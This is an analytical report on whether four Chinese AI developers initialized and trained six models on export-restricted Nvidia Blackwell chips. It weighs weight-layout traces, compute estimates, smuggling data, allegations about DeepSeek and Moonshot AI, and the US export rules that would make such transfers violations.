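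Some developers have a good reason to write one. A team that moves between different chips may want the same starting weights on all of them, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training* includes a simple solution, which is to build every large array from pieces of 40,960 values, a size at which all five tested chips agree. The result then no longer depends on the number of SMs, so it hides which hardware was used. But it would not give a false Blackwell reading. DePue's search would presumably find no match, or a match with far fewer threads.

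The software could produce a false reading only if it used exactly 303,104 or 311,296 threads, and the obvious reason to choose either number is to reproduce weights already made on a Blackwell chip. A company doing that would normally have Blackwell chips, but it might instead be working with a partner that has them or have copied a setting from a partner's code. A false reading is therefore still possible, but it would have to have occurred at four companies to explain all of DePue's results.

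A developer could also forge the trace, since it could write any layout it liked into a new model. But a Chinese company would have little apparent reason to suggest that it had used chips the United States tries to keep from it. If it wanted to mislead people about its hardware, it would do better to fake a Hopper trace.

### Published code, but no independent replication

The code and weight samples DePue published cover five models, according to Jones. One is the older DeepSeek-V3, so the files cover at most four of the six Blackwell models.

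Jones points out that publishing code is not the same as an independent replication, and did not attempt one. Rerunning DePue's scripts on the rows DePue selected will expose misreported results, but could easily repeat an error in the method. A better test would start from the companies' own files, choose new rows, and calculate the layout with newly written code. The AMD test most needs repeating, because it is the only evidence that excludes AMD for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It requires an MI300X as well as an Nvidia chip.

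As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication or a detailed technical criticism. The press has mostly accepted the measurements. Tom's Hardware called them "strong evidence" that Blackwell chips trained the models, which goes further than DePue does, but news coverage is a judgment of plausibility and adds no new data. The lack of criticism is mildly encouraging, because an error in the published comparisons should be easy to find. However, three weeks is not long, and few people have both the skills and a reason to check.

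DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Ant Group and Nvidia do not seem to have responded publicly to the technical findings. Their silence is hard to interpret, since a company might not want to discuss its chips even if it obtained them all lawfully. Any of the four AI developers could do much to clarify premise 1 by releasing the settings and machine logs from the day it created its starting weights.

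## Creating a model's starting weights and training the model

Premise 2, that Blackwell chips also did the training, doesn't follow from premise 1, because creating the starting weights takes far less computation than training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on its two V4 models. At the speed PyTorch's developers measured on Nvidia's old V100, a single chip could generate that many values in about eight seconds. Storing them would take longer, because at 16 bits each they come to 3.2 terabytes, far more than one chip's memory holds. A developer with a single chip would have to fill the arrays one at a time and save each to disk. DePue estimates that training the same model took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips two to three months.

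Most of that time goes to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. Developers then teach it to follow instructions, reason and write code in shorter stages called post-training. For DeepSeek-V3, pretraining took 2,664,000 of the 2,788,000 GPU-hours. Premise 2 is therefore mainly about pretraining.

Unemployment Labs is not entirely consistent about whether training on Blackwell is an inference. The summary of its findings presents it as one, but the first finding is that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained", which is easy to mistake for a measurement.

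### How the chips can change along the way

Moving a model from one machine to another is routine. Developers save copies of the weights during a long run, and the software can load a saved copy on a different type of chip. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's engineers went back to earlier saved states when V4's training became unstable. Their scheduling software can also interrupt any task on the cluster for a more urgent one. A team could therefore create its starting weights on a newly delivered Blackwell test machine, perhaps to check that the model runs, and then train on the Hopper cluster it already had.

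A cluster could also contain both Hopper and Blackwell chips. In one common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. PyTorch's standard tool for this copies the weights from the first process to all the others, so every group starts with the same weights. The trace would then show only the type of chip in the first machine, so a large Hopper cluster would produce a Blackwell trace even if only its first server used Blackwell chips.

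Training one model on both generations of chips is possible but wasteful. The chips have to exchange updates at every step, so the fast ones spend much of their time waiting for the slow ones. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) notes that one slow or failed machine can delay thousands of others. A company with both generations would more likely use them for separate jobs.

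Post-training involves many separate jobs. DeepSeek first trained specialist versions of V4 for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers to train a single final model. Each of these jobs could have run on different chips without changing the trace in the published weights.

In at least one documented case, someone other than DeepSeek later trained a DeepSeek model on other hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910C chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The run adjusted all the model's weights and completed its 800 steps without a failure. Each step used 128 pieces of text of up to 8,192 tokens, so the run covered at most 840 million tokens, compared with the 32 trillion DeepSeek used in pretraining. So little extra training would presumably leave the Blackwell trace in place.

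DeepSeek may have done something similar. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage. If it was post-training, DeepSeek could still have used Blackwell chips for nearly all of the training.

### Kimi K2.7-Code

Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights date from the Hopper era, but a small part shows Blackwell traces. This is the clearest sign that hardware changes during the life of a real model. Moonshot AI most likely added a new component to an old model and created the component's starting values on the Blackwell machine its engineers were using by then.

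This partly supports premise 2. The newest part of the model has the trace of the newest chip, as one would expect if engineers create weights on the machines where they are about to train them. But the case also shows that a trace belongs to an array, not to a whole model. Someone who examined only the small part would conclude that K2.7-Code was trained on Blackwell chips, although Hopper chips probably did most of the training. Examining only the main arrays would miss Blackwell altogether, even if all of the recent training ran on it.

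Small late additions might also explain the six Blackwell readings, though this looks unlikely for Kimi K3. Its 13 well-preserved rows probably hold fewer weights than a Hopper chip has threads, so an array of only those rows would have the same layout on either generation. The evidence for 152 SMs in these rows is most naturally explained if the software filled them as part of a much larger array, such as the model's complete vocabulary table, which must exist before pretraining begins.

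If K3's training took two to three months, it was already under way when Moonshot AI posted K2.7-Code, six weeks before K3. The two models have different Blackwell layouts, so Moonshot AI was probably using two kinds of Blackwell machine at about the same time. It could therefore have created K3's weights on one system and trained the model on another, though the second system may well have been Blackwell too.

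### How often the two steps use the same chips

The main argument for premise 2 is convenience. Training software normally creates the starting weights when it launches, on the chips that will do the training. Most teams have no reason to move weights from elsewhere, which takes extra work and, for a model with trillions of weights, means handling several terabytes of files.

DePue's 24 models with publicly known hardware support this. Besides testing the method, they show how often the chip that started a model matches the chips its developer named. There were no mismatches. If the true rate of mismatches is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in 24 is

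(1 − p)^24

This falls to 5% when p is 11.7%. So with 95% confidence, the mismatch rate is below about 12%, though it could still be as high as roughly one model in eight or nine.

If the rate really were that high, there would be a 46% chance of at least one mismatch among the five separate initializations behind the six Blackwell models, but only about a 1 in 45,000 chance that all five were mismatches. The 24 cases are therefore good evidence that some of these models were trained on Blackwell chips, but much weaker evidence that all of them were.

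These calculations probably overstate the support for premise 2. Models from the same developer are not independent, because a team tends to set up each run as it did the last. If the 24 models reflected the habits of only ten developers, the limit would rise from 12% to 26%. Also, the mismatch that matters here is creating the starting weights on Blackwell chips and then training on other chips. DePue's main findings identify only one Blackwell model among the 24, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia has plenty of Blackwell chips, so its position is very different from that of a company that had managed to get only a few.

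The 12% limit applies to developers like those in the sample, and the four Chinese companies may be different. Hugging Face found no recoverable sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it examined. Developers who name their hardware may have simpler arrangements than those who don't, and a company with restricted chips has a reason not to disclose them.

### What the companies have said about their hardware

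DeepSeek and Moonshot AI used to disclose which chips they had, and both reported using the H800 for earlier models. DePue lists no such disclosure for the MiniMax and Ant Group models.

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of layers, the amount of text, the batch sizes and the learning rates, but not which chips were used for pretraining or how many. It reports that DeepSeek used both Nvidia and Huawei hardware to test a technique for overlapping calculation with communication between chips. The reported speed gains are for running a finished model and for generating answers during post-training, so they don't show which hardware DeepSeek used for pretraining.

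Moonshot AI's July 2026 launch post for Kimi K3 mentions Nvidia's H200 and a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor". These were the test hardware for a programming exercise in which K3 and rival models had up to 24 hours to speed up pieces of chip software. Moonshot AI left the details of training to a later technical report.

If developers did not pretrain these models on Blackwell chips, the alternatives are Hopper or Chinese chips, and Chinese chips seem less likely. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers vacancies at six companies, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Its best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones. It cites GLM-Image as an exception. Zhipu trained that model entirely on domestic chips, but it has only 16 billion weights. Zhipu is also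 the only notable developer for which Hugging Face found published documentation of training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is evidence that large models can be trained on Chinese chips. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 of them to train the model, which has as many weights as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked the claim against the model's size and reported memory limits, and found it technically feasible.

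DeepSeek also has Huawei chips. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell-class chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider that ratio reasonable for running models. For large-scale training, however, they estimate that one GB300 matches eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips, so 16,000 would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells. By DePue's figures, that would be just about enough to train V4-Pro if DeepSeek had the chips early enough and used them for nothing else. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the chips could handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its post-training, but that the evidence does not establish that V4 was pretrained on them.

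Hopper chips are harder to rule out, because three of the four companies were still releasing models initialized on them in 2026, and DeepSeek had a Hopper cluster of known size.

### How many chips the training would take

DePue's best estimates, from about 500 Blackwell chips for MiniMax-M3 to 3,000 for Kimi K3, come from dividing the training compute by what one chip can do during the run:

chips = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (chip throughput × 35% × length of the run)

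The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. The 35% allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because DeepSeek disclosed its cluster. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. An H800 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. So:

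6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

989 trillion × 35% ≈ 346 trillion operations a second per chip

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 346 trillion ≈ 9.5 billion seconds ≈ 2.64 million GPU-hours

DeepSeek reports using 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining. Completing the calculated chip-hours in six to eight weeks would take about 1,950 to 2,600 chips, and DeepSeek's actual cluster had 2,048.

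The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepSeek's disclosed hours imply that its chips ran at 34.6% of their rated 16-bit speed, so an estimate that assumed 35% was bound to match. The estimate also depends on the length of the run, and two to three months would give only 1,200 to 1,800 chips. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 is rated to process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit speed with the same 35% would halve the estimate.

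The same calculation works for the newer models, using Nvidia's 16-bit speeds of about 2,250 trillion operations a second for a B200 and 2,500 trillion for a GB200. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how much text it used for Kimi K3, so the table uses Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's assumption of 35 trillion tokens. The run lengths come from DePue.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Blackwell chips by this calculation | DePue's best estimate |
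|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 650 to 870 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1,400 to 2,100 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3,200 to 4,800 | 2,000 to 3,000 |

The results differ from DePue's by up to a factor of about two, in both directions, but all lie between DePue's lowest and highest figures. The method can't be much more precise than this. Owen reports that DePue admits having little confidence in the numbers, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham call the formula an order-of-magnitude estimate because it leaves out several parts of the work.

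More importantly, the formula can't show that Blackwell did the training. It calculates an amount of work and divides it by the speed of whatever chip one assumes. Dividing by the speed of an H800 shows how long DeepSeek's old cluster of 2,048 would have needed:

| Model | Time on 2,048 H800 chips |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 158 days |
| Kimi K3 | 357 days |

DeepSeek could therefore have trained both V4 models in less than seven months on the chips it had in 2024, so their size does not rule out training on Hopper chips. The company had sixteen months between the releases of V3 and V4, although it also needed chips for other models and for its users.

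The case for premise 2 is probably stronger for Kimi K3 than for V4-Flash, even though V4-Flash has the stronger evidence for premise 1. Moonshot AI released K3 about six months after Kimi K2.5. Training it on Hopper in that time would have taken at least 4,000 chips running continuously, and finishing in three months would have taken about 8,000. Moonshot AI may have had that many, but Blackwell is a more natural explanation for a model of this size.

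If premise 2 is true, the estimates may understate how many chips the companies used, because they cover only the final runs. Developers also train smaller trial versions and test different designs, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's total computing. DePue thinks the companies' total spending on export-controlled chips is likely in the billions of dollars. That estimate assumes more than premise 2 does, because it requires the companies to have also used restricted chips for much of their other work.

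### What training changes about a violation

A violation doesn't depend on premise 2, because an unlicensed shipment is illegal however the chip is used afterwards. Even if a company proved that it did all its pretraining on Hopper chips, any unlicensed export of the chips that created its starting weights would still be illegal.

Whether the models were also trained on Blackwell chips mostly affects how large the violation could be. In principle, five Blackwell chips, one for each separate initialization, could have created the starting weights of all six models, and at DePue's price of $70,000 a chip they would cost $350,000. If the models were also trained on Blackwell, DePue's best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, worth roughly $460 million to $650 million. The number of chips can also matter legally when a company rents them abroad, because the rule of 19 November 2026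 includes a threshold for computing power.

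## Where the chips were and who held them

Premise 3 is that the Blackwell chips went to a place or a company that could receive them only under a US license. Testing it takes two facts about each set of chips: which country they were in, and who owned them. Three arrangements would leave the same trace in a model:

| Arrangement | Where the chips are | Who owns them | Records that would reveal it |
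|---|---|---|---|
| Brought into China | A data center in China | The developer, or an operator that rents them out | Serial numbers, loan filings, customs data |
| Owned abroad | A data center outside China | The developer or one of its subsidiaries | Purchase contracts, company registers |
| Rented abroad | A data center outside China | Another operator | Rental contracts, login records |

A developer can use more than one of these arrangements. It can also create a model's starting weights in one country and train the model in another, because the weights are only files. Whether a license was needed depends on the arrangement.

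Most of the public evidence shows that Blackwell chips have reached China but does not connect them to any model. The rest concerns DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and comes largely from unnamed people, officials who published no proof, or documents that the company involved disputes.

### Blackwell chips in China

The most concrete evidence is a serial number in a loan filing. Shanghai Shuoyao offered computer hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Bloomberg News reviewed the bank's filings from November 2026 and found that the hardware included a GB300 NVL72, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet about two meters tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200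 server at the same Shanghai data center when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Shanghai Kezhan's parent is based in Tokyo, so a chip inside China may belong to a company with a foreign owner.

A borrower can exaggerate what it owns, but a bank has good reason to check the collateral, and Nvidia should be able to trace a serial number to the first buyer. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the US research group Epoch AI, points out that selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, which may explain why anyone would list them in an official document.

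The filings contain little information about scale. One rack has 72 chips, and DePue's best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 chips. Nothing in the filings connects the Shanghai machines to any of the six models.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had once argued that these systems were too big to smuggle. House members had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate testimony. Huang's defense is that Nvidia did not know,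 according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

The admission is somewhat credible because it hurts Nvidia. But Huang was stating a belief, and he named no chip generation, buyer or model. He also said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted its technology or broken export rules. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with ties to the Shanghai data center, smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is still investigating.

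### Estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a single B200 counts as more than two. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached the figure from two directions:

1. **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Epoch listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for claims that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, on the assumption that only about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. This gave 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
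2. **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who do without a middleman. This gave 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about activity that people try to hide. The allegations are also concentrated in two cases, which account for 89% of the 282,000.

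In the larger of the two cases, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth to China. In the other case, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China, which is reasonable because Nvidia has found no proof that any did.

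The research firm SemiAnalysis measures the chips by power demand instead. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Epoch's central estimate is lower, at 466,000 actual chips, but it stops at the end of 2025 and has an upper limit of about 1.1 million, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

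SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources. The public part of its argument uses trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan.

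An indirect route can be lawful, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no license, so the argument depends on price. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. This is good evidence of AI hardware, though not necessarily of Blackwell, because servers full of H200s are expensive too. Lawful H200 sales probably explain only a small part of these imports, since US conditions have complicated shipments and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy, according to The Straits Times.

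Both estimates leave more than enough chips for the six models. Epoch estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 and that roughly half of them, about 140,000, were B200s or B300s. By DePue's best estimates, the five training clusters together would use 5% to 7% of those. The low end of Epoch's range for 2025 is 110,000 chips, and half of that would be 55,000, which is still more than enough.

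All four companies could therefore have trained on smuggled chips. This doesn't make it likely that any particular one did, because chips were also available abroad, and neither estimate includes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent.

### DeepSeek

Both of the main allegations about DeepSeek put its Blackwell chips inside China. In the first, from December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported in *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. According to The Straits Times' account, somebody had taken the hardware apart overseas and brought it into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched." DeepSeek did not respond.

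The second came in February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, and that the US believed the chips were in a data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how DeepSeek got them, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

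The two accounts fit together, since one describes a route and the other a destination. But they may not be independent, because the official and The Information's sources could have drawn on the same intelligence, or the earlier story could have influenced the official. Neither account came with a serial number, invoice or photograph that outsiders could check.

DePue's readings now confirm what both accounts said about the type of chip. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out two months after the official spoke, and their starting weights match Blackwell. DePue's best estimates of 1,000 to 2,500 chips per model are also in line with "several thousand" for the whole project. Being right about the type of chip makes the sources somewhat more believable about its location, but a source can easily know what hardware a company uses without knowing where it is.

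The February account was less accurate on other details. It put the release about a week away, but DeepSeek released V4 in April. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of US chips before publishing the model. DePue could still reproduce nearly all the rows selected from V4-Flash, so DeepSeek either did not try to remove these signs or overlooked the starting values.

Nvidia's objection has weakened somewhat since December 2025. If a 1,500-kilogram rack can reach Shanghai, smuggling several thousand smaller units is plausible, and Huang now accepts that smuggling happens. Still, neither fact is evidence about DeepSeek. It seems most likely that DeepSeek used chips in China, mainly because nobody has reported a specific alternative and the company has never publicly given one.

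### Moonshot AI

In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot AI "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand," probably to train its models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Kratsios called this a breach of US export rules. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot AI responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

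Kratsios made two claims. "Acquired" suggests that Moonshot AI owned some servers, but he did not say whether they were in China or abroad. "Accessed" suggests that it rented the chips in Thailand. His statement is stronger than an anonymous tip because he is a named official and presumably has access to intelligence, but the White House published nothing to support it.

Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) summarizes a different account, which The Information published the same month. People with knowledge of the matter said that Moonshot AI used Blackwell chips at two Chinese companies with data centers in China. Neither company had enough chips for the whole job, so Moonshot AI's engineers had to link eight-chip servers across data centers. By DePue's estimate for K3, that would mean 250 to 375 servers.

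The third claim comes from financing papers that Bloomberg described on 10 November 2026, two days before DePue's report. The papers were for a deal that Moonshot AI had apparently signed in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips. The servers were in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimates is about 350% above the US rate.

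Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a DJI drone distributor, owned the servers. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the papers don't show where that company got them. Lingmeixin used the servers and the Moonshot AI contract as security for a 200 million yuan bank loan.

Moonshot AI disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and took no part in the financing. Its denial deserves some weight, because a small company looking for a loan would benefit from naming a famous customer. Moonshot AI's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, which could mean that someone corrected a false claim or hid a true one. Nvidia and Supermicro said they do no business with the companies involved. That doesn't conflict with the documents, since the servers could have passed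 through several resellers.

The claims also involve different chips, which makes it possible to compare them with DePue's readings:

| Claim about Moonshot AI | Chips | SMs | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios: it acquired servers | GB300 | 152 | Not stated |
| Kratsios: it accessed chips | GB300 | 152 | Thailand |
| Unnamed people: it trained Kimi K3 on linked eight-chip servers | B200 or B300 | 148 | Two companies' data centers in China |
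| Loan documents: it agreed in August to rent 32 servers | B300 | 148 | Qingyang, China |

Kimi K3 has the 152-SM layout, which fits Kratsios's claims, made almost four months before DePue's measurement. The layout does not fit the eight-chip servers, because Blackwell servers of that kind normally contain B200s or B300s, while Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mostly in much larger racks.

Both accounts could be true. Moonshot AI could have created K3's starting weights on a GB300 in Thailand, copied them to China and trained the model there on eight-chip servers. Or The Information's sources may have described other work, such as K3's post-training or an experimental model. The small Blackwell part of Kimi K2.7-Code also suggests Moonshot AI used 148-SM machines somewhere.

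Whatever the truth about the contract, Moonshot AI could not have trained K3 on the Qingyang servers, because it released the model in July and the deal dates from August. At eight chips each, the 32 servers would also provide only 256 chips, fewer than DePue's minimum of 1,000 for K3. Kimi K3.1-Pro, released in November, could have had some of its later training on those servers, but it appears to have started from K3's weights.

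Several other reports suggest that Moonshot AI depends heavily on chips abroad. According to a separate story in The Business Times, the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that it was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that it mainly wanted to run finished models there, but also asked about training clusters.

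Later that month, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US announced its new rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. For comparison, DePue estimates that the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy.

Moonshot AI probably does much of its work abroad, since a company with enough Blackwell chips at home would be unlikely to expect its releases to take twice as long without foreign ones. This doesn't show that it trained K3 abroad, because using overseas chips to answer users' questions would free up chips in China for training. It seems plausible that Moonshot AI used some rented chips in Thailand and some chips in China for K3, but no public evidence shows how it divided the work.

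### Chips outside China

Roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips are going into Malaysia for ByteDance, nearly four times the upper total of DePue's best estimates for all five clusters. This shows how large an overseas arrangement can be, but it is not evidence about the four companies that made the six models, because ByteDance made none of them.

US lawmakers believe the practice is common. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced US chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but he named no developer (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

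There is much less evidence that Chinese companies own Blackwell chips abroad. The US officials who worried about sales to foreign subsidiaries have not publicly accused DeepSeek, MiniMax or Ant Group of buying chips this way. Kratsios's claim that Moonshot AI "acquired" servers comes closest, but he could equally have meant servers in China. The chips might not even be in Asia, since Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

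It can be hard to tell from outside whether a Chinese company owns its chips or rents them. A subsidiary may buy the chips and rent them to its parent, or an independent operator may buy them only because a Chinese customer has promised to rent them for years. In either case, the engineers in Beijing would log in and work the same way.

Chips can also move from one arrangement to another. If the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites did go to China, they began as rental hardware in Southeast Asia and became smuggled hardware. A contract or inspection therefore shows only where chips were on a certain date, and they may have been elsewhere when a developer created a model's starting weights.

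### MiniMax and Ant Group

Hardly anything is public about the chips behind MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash. The earlier allegations that Unemployment Labs mentions do not cover either company, so DePue's readings appear to be the first public evidence that MiniMax and Ant Group used Blackwell chips.

The size of the two models does little to show where their chips were. DePue's best estimate for MiniMax-M3 is about 63 to 75 eight-chip servers. That is roughly twice the size of the disputed Qingyang deal, so two or three such deals inside China would have been enough. The chips for Ling-3.1-flash would fill 16 to 23 racks like the one in Shanghai. A foreign data center could have supplied either cluster just as easily.

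All three arrangements remain possible for MiniMax and Ant Group, which may not have got their chips in the same way as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already differ from each other, and four companies competing for scarce chips have no particular reason to use the same supplier.

### Whether 148 or 152 SMs hint at a location

The trace doesn't show where the chips were, but the number of SMs might be a clue if the two kinds of Blackwell chip tend to be in different places. An eight-chip server with B200s or B300s is fairly easy to move and works in an ordinary data center. A GB200 or GB300 usually comes in a rack that weighs more than a ton and needs special cooling. Smugglers would therefore probably prefer the B200 and B300, which have 148 SMs.

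Epoch AI assumes that B200s made up half of the chips in the Supermicro case and 80% of those missing from Megaspeed. It also cites a Financial Times investigation that found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available chip on China's gray market. The Qingyang documents list B300s. The GB300s whose country Kratsios named were in Thailand.

Suppose that 50% of the Blackwell chips available to Chinese developers abroad had 152 SMs, but only 20% of those in China. If a model was equally likely to have started in either place, a reading of 152 would make the odds

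50% ÷ 20% = 2.5 to 1

in favor of a chip abroad, or a probability of about 71%. A reading of 148 would make the odds 80% ÷ 50%, or 1.6 to 1, in favor of a chip in China, a probability of about 62%. These percentages are invented, since nobody has published the real ones, but they show the problem. Even a large difference between the two markets would leave roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

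There are also known exceptions. The Shanghai filings describe a GB300 rack and a GB200 server, so chips with 152 SMs do reach China. The GB200 was there by late 2025, before any of the six models came out. Chips with 148 SMs are sold worldwide, so finding one in a data center in Malaysia or Thailand would not be surprising. Since a single machine can create the starting weights, one rack in an unusual location could account for a model's reading.

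DeepSeek is a good test of whether SM counts indicate where a model was initialized, because its two V4 models came out in the same month with different counts. The counts alone would suggest that V4-Flash was initialized in China and V4-Pro abroad. The only official statement about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips places them in Inner Mongolia. If that statement covers both models, the guess is wrong for V4-Pro. If it covers only some of DeepSeek's chips, the guess could be right, but DeepSeek would then also have been using unreported Blackwell chips abroad.

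## What makes a chip transfer a violation of US export rules

The US rules on chip exports are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A transfer of chips violates the EAR if all of the following are true:

1. The chips are controlled goods.
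2. Somebody exported them, reexported them or transferred them within a country.
3. The transfer required a license.
4. Nobody had a license for it, and no exception applied.
5. A particular person or company is responsible.

Conditions 1 to 3 together make up premise 3, while conditions 4 and 5 match premises 4 and 5.

### Controlled chips, including those made in Taiwan

The EAR sort controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Powerful AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the requirements for the most powerful chips also apply to other products containing them.

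The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts a chip's speed for the size of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The top class of controlled data-center chips starts at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack enough computing power into a small area. Even a Blackwell chip with half the B200's performance would be well over both thresholds. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, a paper from the US think tank IFP, found that a proposed chip with half the performance of a B300 would exceed the threshold more than 18 times over, apparently based on the 1,600 figure.

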